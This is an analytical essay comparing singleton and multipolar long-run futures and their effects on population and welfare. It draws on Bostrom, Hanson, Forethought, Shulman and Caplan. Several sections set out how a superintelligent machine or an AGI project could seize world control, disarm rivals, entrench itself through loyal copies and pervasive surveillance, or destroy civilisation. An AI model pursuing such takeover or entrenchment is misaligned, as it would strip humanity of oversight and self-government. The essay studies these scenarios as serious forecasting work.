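# Singleton and multipolar futures: which is likelier, and what each would mean for population and welfare

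## What a singleton and a multipolar world are

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level. A multipolar world has several independent powers and no agency above them. Philosophers and economists who study the long-run future use the two terms to ask how civilisation might organise itself over centuries or millions of years, and what that would mean for how many beings exist and how well they live. Today's world is multipolar in this sense, since it has about two hundred states and no body that can command them all. (In international relations the word is narrower: it means several great powers of similar weight, and a world with one superpower is "unipolar". Here a lone superpower changes nothing so long as other states can still defy it.)

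The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the agency at the top of a singleton two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. An empire that a rebel province could bring down lacks the first power, and a world body that decides almost nothing lacks the second even if nobody can overthrow it.

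### The range of cases

A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom also counts a superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans, and a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. These last two are digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and can be duplicated like software, whether they were copied from a brain or built from scratch.

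Bostrom also allows singletons with no ruler. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it, and monitoring and enforcement are feasible, outsiders may do better by joining, and the code can spread to everyone. He counts the result as a singleton only if the code prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. A universal rule against theft presumably wouldn't be enough, but a universal code that settled who may arm, who may claim new territory and how many children or copies anyone may have presumably would.

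His loosest case is convergence. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and everyone who held them would together be an "agency" in his broad sense. This stretches the word a long way. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that a group with identical preferences may still have trouble sharing information or overseeing joint work, and that in principle this could leave the future uncoordinated. Shared values would make a singleton easier to form, but they probably would not amount to one on their own.

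A world government is therefore only one kind of singleton. Assadi bases his definition of government on the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state, a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. A world government would hold that monopoly over all of civilisation. The self-enforcing moral code needs no such monopoly, and a machine that had seized control might have a monopoly of force without legitimacy. Bostrom holds that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, puts the requirement slightly differently, saying that humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent.

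A singleton can contain a great deal of variety. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose inhabitants pursue their own disparate goals and may also decide, directly or through representatives, what the whole should aim at. A machine singleton might stay almost out of sight and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. It might even increase the diversity of its domain on purpose, if that served its goals. Some singletons would be rigid and meddlesome, but Bostrom warns against assuming that all of them would have the vices of a large bureaucracy. A singleton also need not have anyone left to govern. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues note in *Singleton*, their entry for the LessWrong wiki, that a singleton might obliterate civilisation on coming to power.

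A singleton must be supreme over everyone within reach. On Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to rival it. It could end up in an arms race with them, as states do now. Many singletons could exist at once, however, if they were too far apart to affect one another. Whether an order is a singleton therefore depends partly on how far ships and weapons can travel, and it could stop being one without any change in its constitution if a colony became independent.

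### The cases in between

*Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book on machine intelligence, defines a multipolar scenario as any situation where no single agent takes over the world. That covers everything from open war to extensive treaties. These cases are easier to compare if we rank them by how far a common authority can make the separate powers comply.

At the multipolar end, powers accept no common rules and each keeps what it can hold. The present order is somewhere between that and a singleton. Assadi's example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power but withholds help from those it judges to be seeking weapons. It cannot use force against a state that defies it. Assadi would call global institutions a world government if they gained the means to enforce their decisions directly.

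What Assadi calls strong multilateral coordination is further along. The powers remain independent but reliably stop one another from doing things they all want stopped. His small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers there limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, assigned them by lot and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves, with no outside authority. His example among states is the successful campaign to limit ozone-damaging chemicals.

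A treaty could bind much more tightly than that. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes two countries that build all their military and law-enforcement machines to obey a shared treaty, and that can verify each other's machines. Such a treaty might hold indefinitely. Whether it would be a singleton depends on whether it has Bostrom's two powers. A treaty that only bans one class of weapon controls too little, but one that settles territory and taxation, and that every power has signed and none can leave, seems to qualify.

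The boundary between treaties and states isn't sharp, either. Assadi is unsure whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or several, and a worldwide confederation would be just as hard to classify. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a similar arrangement in space, with layers of federation. Broader layers have weaker requirements, until large regions of space share only the ground rules for peaceful relations. An authority able to enforce those few rules against anyone would have much of Bostrom's first power but little of his second.

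Rivals with strong defences are hard to place on this scale. They have a defensive advantage, meaning that holding territory or resources takes much less effort than seizing them. In Hanson (2008), an economist's study of space colonisation, even a moderately developed settlement, or "oasis", could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to capture it, though an attacker might still be able to destroy it with long-distance weapons. These powers have no common authority, so they belong at the multipolar end, yet they can ignore one another, and each could govern its own territory much as a singleton governs everything. Assadi treats strong defensive advantage as one of three conditions, alongside world government and strong multilateral coordination, that could prevent an evolutionary future, his term for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one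 would have chosen. The strength of competition therefore matters at least as much for population and welfare as the number of powers.

### Four separate questions

Discussions of the two orders can easily confuse four questions: how likely each order is, how many beings it would hold, what income they would have, and how good their lives would be. An answer to one rarely settles another. For instance, Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, but he also says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

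Goldstein and Salib observe that total output could be enormous while consumption per person stayed not far above today's, provided that population kept growing. A lower reference point is subsistence income, the income per person at which a population just replaces itself. According to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, most people for most of human history had about this much, enough to survive and raise an average of two children to maturity. For a digital mind, the equivalent would be roughly the cost of its hardware and energy, including replacements. The Malthusian model, in which population growth absorbs every gain in output, gives one reason to expect incomes to fall to that level.

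Whether a world is rich or poor on average also depends on whether intelligent machines are counted. An economist at Econlib, restating a view of Hanson's, describes a future in which humans consume well above subsistence while the machines, which are vastly more numerous, earn only enough to subsist. In a hypothetical world where 10 billion humans have $100,000 a year each and 990 billion machines have $100 each, the average income is $100,000 among humans and about $1,100 when the machines are included.

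Income also differs from welfare. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so two worlds with the same total income can differ in total welfare, as Goldstein and Salib note in their defence of redistribution. They also point out that the standard theorems of welfare economics measure welfare by the preferences people reveal in what they choose to consume, whereas a hedonist cares about pleasure. The shift from foraging to farming is a starker example of the difference between income and welfare. Farming drew more food from the same land and so supported more people, but Assadi reports that early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the foragers they displaced.

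With digital minds the gap could be wider still, because designers or competition might alter the minds themselves. Assadi suggests that competitive pressure could make such minds enjoy their work more, or make them more afraid of underperforming. A delighted worker and a terrified one might earn the same subsistence income. Subsistence is the income a population needs to replace itself, and lives at that income could be above or below the neutral level of welfare, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. How to weigh many such lives against fewer and better ones is a further question for population ethics.

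### Time scales and lock-in

All four answers can change with the date. Some arguments concern the next few centuries, and others the whole period in which civilisation could exist. Forethought estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Assadi raises the case of a world government that lasts a million years and then breaks up. If the Earth stayed habitable for 500 million years, that government would have ruled for 0.2 per cent of the time. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and a civilisation that had spread among them might last as long. Long before that, in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. By Bostrom's rule about distance, a singleton that spanned several groups would then become several singletons.

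Near-term events can still matter on these scales if they cause lock-in. A lock-in event is one after which the range of likely long-run outcomes is much narrower than before. Forethought adopts this definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, but concedes that it is imprecise because nobody has said how much narrowing is enough. Things can still change after lock-in. For example, a society could lock in an endless cycle of booms and busts.

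Lock-in can occur under a singleton or in a multipolar world. A world dictator might later cede power or reconsider his values, so a singleton can leave the future partly open, although Forethought expects dictatorship to make lasting entrenchment more likely. A multipolar world can be more rigid than a singleton if star systems are easy to defend and the first to arrive keep what they claim. The initial division of space could then last indefinitely, except for what the owners trade or give away.

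### The two opposing arguments

The argument against a multipolar world is that each power must adopt whatever makes its rivals stronger or fall behind them, even if its inhabitants would prefer not to. If digital minds are cheap to copy, someone will copy them, and their numbers will grow until, as Hanson put it on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, wages are near subsistence. The result is a vast, poor population, unless an arms race or a scramble for resources causes a collapse first.

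Those who fear a singleton see the same competition as a safeguard. Bostrom observes that when one state among many stagnates, others may overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, and better technology arrives from abroad, but a singleton that goes wrong has no neighbours. Its rulers may also need only a few supporters. Drawing on a theory of how leaders stay in office, Goldstein and Salib expect such rulers to buy their supporters' loyalty with private benefits instead of spending on goods for everyone. The result would be stagnation, or a small population kept for the convenience of those at the top.

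## How a single world power could arise

Earth has never had a singleton, so a forecast of one has to rely on a long-run trend or an account of how it would form. In these accounts, the other powers consent, lose a war, or become too small to matter.

### Extending the historical trend

People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also have regional alliances and international bodies. Bostrom, citing Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* (1999), thinks extrapolating this trend points to a singleton. Assadi finds a similar trend in the history of life, which began with single cells and later produced multicellular organisms, ant colonies and wolf packs.

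But Assadi also observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and no organism has included all of life, except perhaps the first. On this reading, history has been a contest among rivals, and a forecaster should expect that to continue.

Neither observation is strong evidence. For most of history nobody had the technology to govern the world, as Assadi concedes, so the absence of a world state until now is weak evidence about a century in which one is feasible. The trend is weak evidence because large states grew up among other states, and the need to fight or deter them was one reason their provinces stayed together. Going from several powers to one would remove that reason. International bodies are also a doubtful latest stage in the trend, because most can't force a state to do anything.

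Technology does not clearly favour either a singleton or a multipolar world. Bostrom expects better surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence to make a singleton easier to create, but thinks cryptography could make centralised control harder as more of life moves online.

### Union by consent

National elites could hand power to global organisations, gradually or all at once. Assadi thinks countries have arguably been converging since the end of the Cold War, through official institutions, activist networks and a shared policy debate. His example is human cloning, which very different countries regulate in similar ways. He also reports Hanson's argument that national elites are merging into a single global elite, which might in time become a kind of world government. This would presumably need no founding treaty, since officials in different capitals would already be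 making the same decisions.

Bostrom expects that support for a singleton could grow if only a singleton can solve some coordination problems and those problems become more pressing. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. A new ideology could also lead to union. Assadi points out that someone in 600 AD wondering which state would come to control the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

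World government has more public support than one might expect. Hanson collects polls on the subject in his blog essay *Is World Government Inevitable?* In March 1951, 49 per cent of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government with power over every country's armed forces, and 36 per cent did not. A survey of 21,890 people in 2006 and 2007 found that large majorities favoured giving the United Nations a standing peacekeeping force. In a line added in July 2026, Hanson puts worldwide support for a democratic world government focused on global issues at about 72 per cent.

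These polls are a poor guide to what states will do. The United States still commands its own army 75 years after the 1951 poll. Saying yes to a pollster requires no sacrifice, but the strongest states would have to give up the most. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note about who should control advanced AI, calls global democratic control probably infeasible for this reason. The Cato Institute opposes world government on principle, arguing that it could turn totalitarian. Bostrom allows that if a singleton would do more harm than good, enlightened resistance might make one less likely.

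Assadi finds it much easier to imagine nearly all countries joining voluntarily than all of them. A voluntary union might therefore end up threatening the holdouts, as the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed in 1950. In an essay that Hanson quotes, Russell wanted the English-speaking countries to form an alliance and attract others with economic and military inducements. Once the alliance was strong enough, it would treat any great power that still refused to join as a public enemy and, if necessary, go to war with it.

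### Conquest after uneven growth

Russell's plan depended on the alliance becoming much stronger than anyone outside it. Assadi considers how one country could gain such an advantage by growing faster. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent and turned a politically marginal country into a leading military power. A similar acceleration today, he suggests, might raise China's or the United States' share from about 15 per cent to, say, 95 per cent. The gap could also open if some countries stagnated for a long time while their rivals kept growing at ordinary modern rates.

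The comparison with Britain slightly overstates how far one country could pull ahead. For Britain's share to rise from 1 to 15 per cent, its output had to rise about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15 per cent to about 75 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would require a factor of more than 100. Three-quarters of world output would still be an extraordinary share, but Britain's history is a reason for caution, because it never conquered the other great powers and several of them industrialised within a few generations. Assadi raises the possibility that many countries might also accelerate at nearly the same time in the future, which would leave the balance of power about where it was.

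Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle, because a poor state that has them can threaten a rich one with losses that no victory would justify. Assadi thinks a coalition with 5 per cent of world output might have considerable leverage over one with 95 per cent. He puts North Korea's economy at about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

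Deterrence could fail if the technology changed. Assadi suggests that if one nuclear power learned to block missiles and the others did not, it might be able to conquer the world. A country with an economy several times larger than all the others combined would presumably have a better chance of developing such a defence, but no guarantee of success. It would also have to trust the defence to work the first time, against every means of delivery, and rivals who saw the defence being developed would have a reason to strike before it was ready.

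### Outgrowing everyone without a war

A country might become the single world power without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how the leader in AI might come to produce more than 99 per cent of world output by growing faster than everyone else. The argument is explicitly speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

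Under ordinary exponential growth, a country eight times the size of another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. Forethought expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Assadi defines as AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or effectively than humans can. A country could then use its output to build more computers and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up, and would do so sooner in larger economies. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

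An example with invented numbers shows how large the feedback's effect could be. Suppose the world has two economies, with outputs of 60 and 40, that share neither goods nor technology. Each grows according to dY/dt = aY², so its growth rate is aY and doubles whenever its output does. The solution is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − aY₀t), the same form of equation that Forethought uses. If the leader's growth rate starts at 10 per cent a year, the follower's starts at 6.7 per cent, and their outputs develop as follows.

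| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

As year 10 approaches, the leader's output goes to infinity, while the follower's only triples, to 120. (The difference 1/follower − 1/leader stays at 1/120, so the follower's output approaches 120 as 1/leader approaches zero.) Real output can't be infinite, so some limit must slow the leader's growth before year 10.

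Suppose that land, energy and materials cap each economy at 1,000. The leader reaches the cap after 9.4 years, when it has about 90 per cent of world output, but the follower keeps growing and reaches the same cap after 14.4 years. The two economies are then equal, unless the leader used its five years of dominance to change the outcome.

Copying shortens that period. Suppose the follower can imitate the leader's methods after a year, so that its output is always at least two-thirds of the leader's output a year earlier. The leader's share then peaks at 80 per cent and is back to 60 per cent a year after the leader reaches its cap.

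Trade can prevent the gap from opening. If the two economies share goods and technology so fully that each one's growth rate depends on their combined output, they grow at the same rate and the split stays at 60 to 40. Both also become rich sooner, since the explosion comes in year 6 instead of year 10. A leader that wants to dominate must therefore accept slower growth to slow its rival even more.

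#### What the leader would need

Trade also determines who counts as the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and Forethought notes that if the rest of the world traded among itself, it would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to stay ahead without trading with the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share through AI. It estimates that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, less than Assadi's figures imply, and calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

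No country makes everything it needs. The supply chain for computer chips alone runs through many countries. In one of Forethought's examples, a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leading country would still be ahead, though, and would soon recover if output then doubled every year or faster. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

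Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Copying a technology is easier than discovering it, which is partly why Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Rivals can also hire spies, hack computers, take apart exported robots, or train their own models on the output of a model they pay to use. Many of the world's factories and workers are also outside any one country, so if German workers use American AI to learn how to build better robots in German factories, the robots will be in Germany.

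To stop this, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making very profitable sales, and maintain the ban. Forethought considers two situations in which a government might do so. The United States and its allies could extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. Or a small group could seize power in one country and use obedient AI to run both the government and the economy. The first would leave a bloc of several states, which would be a singleton only if its members could act as a single agent.

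Members of a bloc might also worry about setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal parties can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Members who foresee this may prefer to avoid the first split. Forethought doubts that this worry would stop a single country, whose government can prevent part of it from splitting off, or a bloc with a strong common ideology.

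#### Taking the solar system

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest could have an economy larger than any possible on Earth. If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, a country with 60 per cent of world output would get 60 per cent of the solar system, and the balance of power between them would not change. It would change only if one country could take nearly everything by being first or somewhat stronger, and Forethought leaves open whether one could.

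Even without such an advantage, space could make a temporary lead permanent. In the illustration above, the leader briefly had 90 per cent of output before its rival caught up. If the leader had claimed 90 per cent of the solar system at that moment, and could hold it, catching up in technology would not have made the rival its equal.

JS Denain and Anson Ho object that forecasters often assume smarter AI is enough to produce vast solar collectors and similar projects, without seriously analysing how hard they are to build (summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If the work takes decades, rivals have time to copy the technology or claim their own share.

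Forethought also asks whether a single company could come to own more physical capital than the rest of the world. Suppose it had $1 trillion of robots and factories and a monopoly on the best AI, while everyone else had about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought originally thought doubling that fast was unlikely just after AGI and estimated a doubling time of about a year, but later judged monthly doubling more plausible if a burst of AI-driven improvement in AI came first. The company would also need its government not to intervene.

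### The first AGI project

Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone having planned it. Someone has to decide whom the AGI will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then improves AI very quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), the project will soon have systems far more capable than anyone else's. It might use them to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then decide whether to give the power back.

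Whether one project could become the single world power depends largely on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, how far the project can sustain it without outside suppliers, and who runs the project. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to succeed, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force. A government has no higher authority over it, but other states could threaten war, or refuse to sell it essential parts for making chips, unless it shared the AI. A consortium of governments would be harder to threaten, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer enemies outside.

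To make such a government less dangerous, Forethought recommends a temporary arrangement under a coalition of democracies, with fixed voting weights for each country. The weights would be fixed because after AGI a country could multiply its citizens very quickly, as digital minds or with artificial wombs and robot carers. Under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could then take control. The coalition would also have to reassure outsiders, who might otherwise steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack.

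The note's author left it unfinished, does not plan to continue it, and calls its recommendations "weakly held". The argument depends on people being able to make AGI do what they intend, and on a large intelligence explosion. Forethought lists the possibility that bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and not much happens. It claims only that nobody can rule out an explosion that is very fast, sustained and concentrated.

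### How long leads last in practice

The first project could take over only if it were well ahead of its rivals, and there are now some data on how far ahead AI developers get. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of language model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. The longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. Seventeen models led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

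These figures make companies' leads look shorter than they are, because a company's new model can replace its own earlier one. According to Epoch AI's table, o1 replaced another OpenAI model, o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI was ahead for about six and a half months in total. The index also ranks models by release, and a company may have a better model it has not released. On the other hand, the index counts any gain as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

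Countries are further apart in AI capability than the best companies are. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models in Epoch AI's table, came out in May 2026 with about the same score that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached six months earlier. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that models anyone can download have trailed the best private ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

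How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast the economy is growing. When its rival starts, the leading country's output will be about 40 per cent larger if output doubles every year, and 64 times as large if it doubles every month. Forethought estimates that physical capital would double in one year just after AGI. At that rate, leads of the present size would not be enough for one country to outgrow the world. They could be enough if growth became much faster, or if the leader used the time to sabotage everyone else.

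### Copies that act as one agent

Digital minds might unite more easily than humans, because copies of the same mind begin with the same values. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, software models of particular human brains that are accurate enough to do the original person's work. An organisation could save a copy of an emulation whose loyalty it had thoroughly tested, run as many duplicates as it wanted, and replace each with a fresh one after a short time, before experience could change its values. This works only if the duplicates are willing to be deleted. Shulman calls a group willing to make such sacrifices for its shared aims a superorganism.

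He gives two reasons to expect superorganisms to spread. First, they would be more productive, since each task could go to a copy saved when it was freshest and most alert. This alone might multiply output severalfold on short jobs. Second, they would be formidable in war. Retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attacker's people would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism would regard it as routine because it could replace the lost copies as soon as it had new hardware. Nuclear deterrence, which protects small states from large ones, might therefore not stop a superorganism from launching a surprise attack that would destroy its enemy.

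A single superorganism could also hold a country together. Shulman imagines billions of copies whose loyalties never drift staffing the army, civil service and police, with perhaps one copy to watch each of the remaining residents. Two countries with such governments could then enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams. The inspectors could go anywhere, but would send only short public messages and regularly return to an earlier saved state, so that they could report violations without carrying secrets home. More countries could join until together they amounted to a singleton.

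Hanson is unconvinced, arguing in *Shulman On Superorgs* that successful organisms and organisations share values closely within a brain or a team, but much less across a nation. He expects the same of emulations. Copies that specialise in different jobs would learn different things, and nobody may be able to merge what they learned back into one mind, so constantly resetting them would sacrifice innovation. Property, contracts and trade already provide most of the benefits of coordination with fewer drawbacks. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that organisations would be somewhat larger than today's.

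Hanson's reply works well against the idea that productivity alone would make superorganisms grow until one covered the world, but it is less convincing about security. Contracts need someone to enforce them, and a police force that nobody can bribe or divide would give its ruler a power that no government has had. The mechanism therefore looks better suited to extending the control of an already dominant state than to creating one. Shulman describes his paper as a very brief sketch.

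### How likely is a singleton?

Few of these writers give a number. Bostrom calls the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, "more likely true than not". In *Is World Government Inevitable?*, Hanson is inclined to think a government of the world or the solar system "very likely in the long run", though he would rather it did not start before people can coordinate well enough. Forethought thinks the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, but is unsure whether it would make that effort. Assadi deliberately offers no estimate.

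Bostrom's claim that a singleton will eventually form has no time limit. If the chance of one forming were a constant 1 per cent per century, the chance of at least one within 10,000 years would be about 63 per cent. A person could therefore agree with him and still think it very unlikely that anyone alive today will see one. But the chance may change over time. Shulman notes that a singleton may no longer be feasible once civilisation has spread through space, in which case most of the probability falls before then.

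Russell predicted in 1950 that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with humanity extinct, civilisation in ruins, or a single government holding all the major weapons of war. It ended with several nuclear powers and no government above them. He wrongly assumed that a dangerous rivalry could not continue. Anyone who argues today that the world must soon either unite or collapse needs to explain why such a rivalry can't continue this time.

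## How long each order would last

Russell misjudged how long a rivalry could continue, but a more general argument doesn't depend on his estimate. A singleton could form however long a multipolar world has lasted, and if singletons never dissolve, one only has to form once. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) notes that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will probably end up in one, given enough time. This implies that multipolar worlds are temporary and singletons permanent only if singletons are stable and multipolar worlds are not.

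### A two-state model

This example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose that each year a multipolar world has a chance f of becoming a singleton, and a singleton has a chance d of breaking up into rival powers. Let p be the probability that the world is under a singleton. Each year p rises by f(1 − p) as singletons form and falls by dp as they dissolve. These changes balance when p = f/(f + d), which is also the long-run share of time the world spends under a singleton. The results below assume that f is 0.1 per cent, so that multipolar periods last 1,000 years on average.

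| Chance of dissolving each year (d) | Average life of a singleton | Long-run share of time under one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 91% |
| 0 | unlimited | 100% |

Two people who agree completely about how singletons form could therefore disagree about whether the world will spend 9 or 91 per cent of its future under one, if their estimates of d differ. If d is zero, f only determines how soon the last multipolar period ends.

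The model unrealistically treats all singletons as equally durable. Suppose instead that one in ten never dissolves and the rest last a century on average. It would then take an average of ten singletons to get a permanent one. At the same f, that would take about 11,000 years, and the world would be under a singleton from then on. In the very long run, then, the typical singleton matters much less than the most durable kind with a real chance of forming.

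The chance of formation, f, could also fall to zero if Shulman is right that a singleton may stop being feasible once civilisation has spread through space. If f were 0.1 per cent a year for 500 years and zero afterwards, the chance that a singleton ever forms would be only 39 per cent.

A change of ruler does not dissolve a singleton. If a coup captures a world government intact, the world still has one agency at the top. China remained one state after Mao Zedong died, although Deng Xiaoping moved it towards a market economy, whereas the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states. Only the Soviet case is the kind of event d measures, so the short lives of past regimes make singletons look more fragile than they would be.

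### What has ended regimes so far

Totalitarian regimes have tried harder than most to control everything that might threaten them, yet the main ones were short-lived. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession plans as the usual causes. In extracts from a draft chapter that he posted at Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether these regimes were inherently short-lived or ended by accident. If they ended by accident, future rulers could learn from how they ended.

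Foreign rivals are the easiest cause to remove, since a singleton has none within reach. Rivals have ended states by invasion, as when the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire about a century after it formed. They have also ended states by outperforming them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. But rivals also help to hold a state together, so removing them would lower d by less than the list of conquered empires suggests.

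Caplan thinks succession did more than anything else to change the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China. In the extracts at Econlib, he says a totalitarian state with freer neighbours faces a dilemma, because keeping up with them means exposing its future leaders to demoralising outside influences. A reader quoted in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, Caplan's book club commentary at Econlib, summarises his view as saying that such regimes could last indefinitely if later rulers were as ruthless as the founders, but that Stalin's successors lost their nerve.

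Rulers who did not age would not need successors, but this by itself might change little. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably most dictators lose power for other reasons first, so ending ageing would matter most for a ruler who had already removed the other threats. Suppose a dictator has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing power to a coup, revolt or invasion, and a 3 per cent chance of losing it to age-related death or illness. He would last just under eight years on average, or ten if he didn't age. Without the other threats, he would last 33 years on average if he aged and indefinitely if he didn't.

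A revolt can succeed because soldiers and officials join it or stand aside, or because the rebels defeat those who stay loyal. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that loyal AGI systems could replace every supporter a regime relies on, so that none could desert it, and could outnumber everyone else by so much that no rebellion could win.

New technology has undermined old orders too. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured more hierarchical government, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that any invention could enable a powerless faction to overthrow a dominant coalition. Once people had invented everything important, there would be no more surprises of this kind.

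In the finished chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), which he quotes at Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork. The estimate combines the chance that such a government forms with the chance that it lasts, so 10 per cent for forming and 50 per cent for lasting would give the same answer as 50 and 10. It also excludes world governments that are not totalitarian. Caplan's number is therefore compatible with very different values of d. In the two-state model, a singleton has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years if d is 0.01 per cent, and about one chance in 23,000 if d is 1 per cent.

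Caplan worries that people who fear other catastrophes will unite the world to prevent them, and that the union will be more dangerous than those catastrophes.

### A constitution enforced by machines

*AGI and Lock-in* is the most detailed account of how someone might bring d close to zero. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AGI exists and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up an institution and let it defend itself. They argue that the institution could then pursue its founders' aims for at least millions of years. They say little about whether anyone would want to set up such an institution.

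The founders would begin by recording what they wanted. A written constitution can't cover every question, and eventually none of its writers will be left to ask. The founders could instead store whole minds, either emulations of themselves or AGIs that had questioned them at length about difficult cases. When a new dilemma arose, the institution would start up a stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling.

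The record would then have to survive. Computers can keep several copies of it and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong in about 0.03 per cent of checks, and the majority of nine in about one check in 80 million. This works only if the errors are independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread copies around the world and replace any it lost.

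The institution would also need staff who shared its aims. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI chosen goals, but the three authors think the problem is easier here than in general, for three reasons. AGI of roughly human ability would be enough. The institution could ban competing systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own. And the staff's values would not have to match the founders' exactly.

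Loyal staff might still change as they learned about the world. Human values, at least, seem to consist of many intuitions and habits of thought, which new experience can alter. The institution would therefore give most control to systems that had changed little. It would often reset its workers to a tested state, as Shulman's superorganisms would. If a researcher needed a long time to think about a subject, copies that had thought about it much less would have to approve each new idea. For important rulings, the institution would start many copies of the original judge, give them the evidence in different orders and let them argue. The paper acknowledges that treating human minds this way would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might matter morally too.

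Some questions might make the judges disagree hopelessly, or lead the better-informed judges to conclusions that the others thought plainly wrong. The institution could forbid such questions. A sufficiently cautious institution could stop all philosophy and technological progress.

Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Like the government of copies that Shulman imagined, it could assign a watcher to each person. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that renting computing power comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the whole world produces. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion, which a wealthy world government could afford. According to the paper, the institution probably wouldn't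 need to watch people so closely. It might only have to prevent them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or escaping to parts of space it didn't control.

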